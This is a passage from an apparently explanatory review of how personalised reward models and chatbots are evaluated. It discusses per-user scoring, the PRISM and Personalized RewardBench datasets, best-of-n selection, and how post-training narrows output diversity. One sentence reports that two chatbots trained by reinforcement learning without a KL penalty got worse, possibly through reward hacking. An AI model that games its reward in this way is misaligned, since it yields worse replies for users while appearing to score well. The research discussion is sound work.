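1. Hold out data by user and by time. Some users should be absent from training, to show how the system treats newcomers. For the others, train on earlier conversations and test on later ones. A random split can put parts of one conversation in both sets, so a model may do well by recognising the topic.
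2. Score every user separately, preferably from that person's own reactions, since an LLM judge can overlook the correction a user asked for.
3. Report the spread of the scores and the average for the worst-served tenth of users, as well as the overall average.
4. Compare the system with a pooled baseline trained on the same data.
5. Give the system another user's profile and repeat the test. If the scores barely change, the system is not benefiting from information about the individual.
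6. Test again after users' preferences change, as the four-phase test of the PAHF assistant did.

Chance complicates the third step, as it did with MRM's worst-served users. If each user rates 20 replies, the worst-served tenth will average about 57% for model B and 13% for model A. In new ratings from the same people, those averages should rise to about 75% and 20%.

The spread of user scores should also be compared with what chance would produce. Chance alone gives model B's user scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, while the standard deviation of model A's scores is about 29 points. A standard deviation of 10 points would therefore not be evidence that the chatbot treats users unequally.

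Swapping profiles can also change how we interpret a good score. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* compared several methods, including VPL, PAL and LoRe, for choosing the best of 64 replies for a user. Giving each user someone else's fitted weights or past choices changed the score by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, so almost none of any improvement over random choice came from using the right user's data. The methods may have had little left to personalise because the chatbot had already received the right user's profile when it wrote the replies.

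### How much real people disagree

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. After a participant's first message, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In the representative US sample, even the most popular model was rated highest only 45% of the time. With four replies, a model chosen at random would come first 25% of the time, so participants agreed to some extent. In the other 55% of cases, participants weren't necessarily unhappy with the most popular model, because its reply may have been almost as good as the one they rated highest.

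Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed even among people who had asked practically the same question, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Differences in what people asked about therefore don't fully explain the disagreement.

PRISM probably overstates disagreement about everyday requests, because the researchers asked participants to spend two thirds of their conversations on personal values or controversial subjects. They also used models from 2023 and told them to keep replies to 50 words. When participants rated what mattered to them in general, most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, and these averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which averaged 54.

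PRISM also has too few comparisons per person to score individuals precisely. The median participant supplied 19, so if a reward model predicts 65% of that person's choices correctly, the standard error of the score is about 11 percentage points. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has a median of 67 comparisons per person, which reduces the standard error to about 6 points.

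Researchers can also ask many people to rate the same reply. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely for the replies that divided people most. Part of this drop is expected, since divisive replies tend to have middling averages, and small differences between averages are hard to predict. But the result suggests that a reward model's accuracy on a typical benchmark is weak evidence of how well it performs where users disagree.

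### A benchmark for individual preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognise the reply that suits a particular person. It has 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question has a list of points the answer should cover, based on what the user said they needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that covered these points and another that deliberately left them out.

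Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and scored them from 1 to 5. The table gives the range of average scores across the three subjects.

| Quality | Answer that fits the user | Answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Coverage of the user's points | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

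The paired answers differ mainly in how well they fit the user. The researchers conclude that this is the only difference, but the poorly fitting answers also scored between 0.3 and 0.7 points lower on the general qualities. A reward model could therefore choose correctly in some pairs by scoring general quality alone. The annotators judged fit from the list of points, and nobody asked the users.

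The best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, chose the fitting answer in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. When it also received the list of points, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. The pairs are therefore clear enough to judge, and the hard part is working out what the user wants.

In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user. The 76% therefore measures how often general standards favour the answer that fits the user. This is a useful pooled baseline, but it doesn't measure personalisation. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt generally made the reward models less accurate. The researchers trained another model to predict the user's list of points from those questions. Giving the reward models these predictions recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original scores.

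With one question per user, the benchmark can't score individual users or identify the worst-served tenth of them. A reward model could fail the same kind of person every time, and the benchmark would show only the average.

### Whether a high score leads to a better chatbot

The researchers also tested whether reward models that did well on the benchmark led to better replies. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 replies from a very small chatbot and, separately, to supply the reward for training that chatbot by reinforcement learning. An LLM judge then scored the replies on how well they covered each user's points.

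The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and reply quality was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Two earlier personalisation benchmarks, based on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of at most 0.14. With only six reward models, correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 can easily arise by chance, although *Personalized RewardBench* describes its own correlation as strong. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both practical tests.

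Training had no KL penalty, and two of the six trained chatbots scored worse than the untrained one, possibly because of reward hacking. A test on fixed pairs of replies would not detect reward hacking, so developers still need to test the trained chatbot itself.

### Good replies that reward models overlook

A chatbot may fail a user because it cannot write a suitable reply or because the reward model prefers a different one. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* tried to separate these causes. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small chatbot, was given the user's profile in its prompt and wrote 64 replies to each request. The requests came from nine datasets and included writing a headline in a particular journalist's style and explaining why a product would suit a customer.

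The researchers scored every reply with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its wording appears in the same order in a reference text for that user. They compared the reply with the highest score, which developers could not identify in practice, with the one a reward model chose:

share of gain captured = (score of chosen reply − score of a single reply) / (score of best reply − score of a single reply)

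If a single reply scores 0.20, the best of 64 replies scores 0.30, and the reply the reward model picks scores 0.21, then the reward model achieves 10% of the possible gain.

The best of four general reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, captured 23% of the gain on one dataset and less than 12% on each of the other eight. On questions needing long answers, its choice was no better than a single reply. A model with 30 million parameters, trained to predict the ROUGE-L scores, captured between 12% and 66% of the gain.

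These results suggest that much of the loss happens when the reward model compares replies. The chatbot can already write a reply closer to what the user wants, but a general reward model scores another reply higher. Training the chatbot on those scores could make the well-fitting replies rarer. Selecting replies with a personal reward model would avoid this.

The possible gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the highest of 64 noisy scores will usually be well above average even if no reply fits the user better. BLEU, another measure of shared wording, gave its highest score to the same reply as ROUGE-L in only 12% to 37% of cases. The reference texts for the long answers came from *Personalized RewardBench* and were written by Gemini 3 Flash, so the test measured similarity to that model's answers. The study did not collect people's preferences among the replies.

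### Replies that users never see

Even a perfect reward model can only choose among replies the chatbot has written. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four replies to everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the replies to reflect different values. For example, if someone said they were struggling with a loss, one reply might offer religious comfort and another secular advice.

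The study used two dimensions from international surveys of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country, though they were centred near the balanced replies. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same requests in English. Nearly all the models' average scores fell in a region of secular and self-expression values that contained only 41% of the human scores.

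When one model wrote four ordinary replies, the set included a traditional one just 15% of the time and one emphasising security 30% of the time. If all four replies are secular, a religious user's choice among them may show which length or tone they prefer, but not their religious preferences. Adding more users or personalising the reward model can't recover a preference that no one could express in the comparison.

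Asking a model to write four replies representing diverse values raised these rates to 60% and 53%. The models could therefore write the missing replies but seldom did so by default. The researchers also trained models to favour one of the four kinds of values. Training on comparisons between ordinary replies had little effect, but models trained on the more diverse replies usually beat the originals in 70% to 90% of comparisons. An LLM judge made the choices in this experiment, so the results show that the comparisons contained the necessary information, but not that real users would choose as consistently.

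Developers should therefore check the range of replies before they blame the reward model. If they know which differences matter, asking the model for diverse replies is an easy fix. It works less well for unusual preferences that the developers would not think to ask for and the model would not cover unprompted.

### Do language models all give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's 50 replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen, a model from Alibaba, produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

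In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show that these figures exaggerate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is close to zero. But two replies to the same request share a subject and often a format. Even when such replies expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the sameness.

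Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the original study had no human answers for comparison. In their own test, 80.5% of the model replies compared time to a river, but people might often do that too. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) included human answers and generally found sameness across 13 languages. The gap between models and people depended much more on how well a model handled the language than on the language itself.

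### How far feedback training is to blame

Theory gives good reason to suspect feedback training, because a low β can greatly amplify a slight majority preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) notes that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, if people prefer a word to its synonym 55% of the time, training could raise that word's share of uses from 50% to 88%.

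Measurements of real models show that much of the narrowing happens earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using saved versions of Olmo 3, an open model. They measured how much 16 replies to the same request differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety in the model before any of this training.

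| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating examples | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left by that stage. The examples Think imitated came from two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix. Versions trained directly with reinforcement learning, without the first two stages, kept 93% of their variety on average. The effect of each stage therefore depends on its data and on the stages before it. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement.

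In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the sameness begins when a model first learns from large amounts of text. They fine-tuned a model on 30 metaphors that avoided the subjects they planned to test, and it still strongly preferred to compare time to a river. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not change this, but repeating the example five to seven times did. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new habit, but it more easily strengthens an existing one.

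Preference training still contributes to narrowing a model's output. In a separate set of models, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probability among possible continuations. The measure fell from 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning to 2.17 with DPO and 2.19 with reinforcement learning. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new replies avoided part of the drop.

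None of these experiments isolates what training on user feedback does to a model. Olmo 3's preference pairs relied on language models' output and judgements, and its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that software could check. The results suggest that user feedback probably isn't the only cause of sameness, but they don't show how much it adds.

Variety is also different from fit. A chatbot that chooses between short and long replies at random gives varied replies, but they are the wrong length for each user half the time. A well-personalised chatbot might always give one person short replies and another long ones. To measure how user feedback affects individual fit, researchers would need separate scores for each user, comparing copies of the same model trained with and without that feedback. Meta did not publish such scores for its experiment with hearts.
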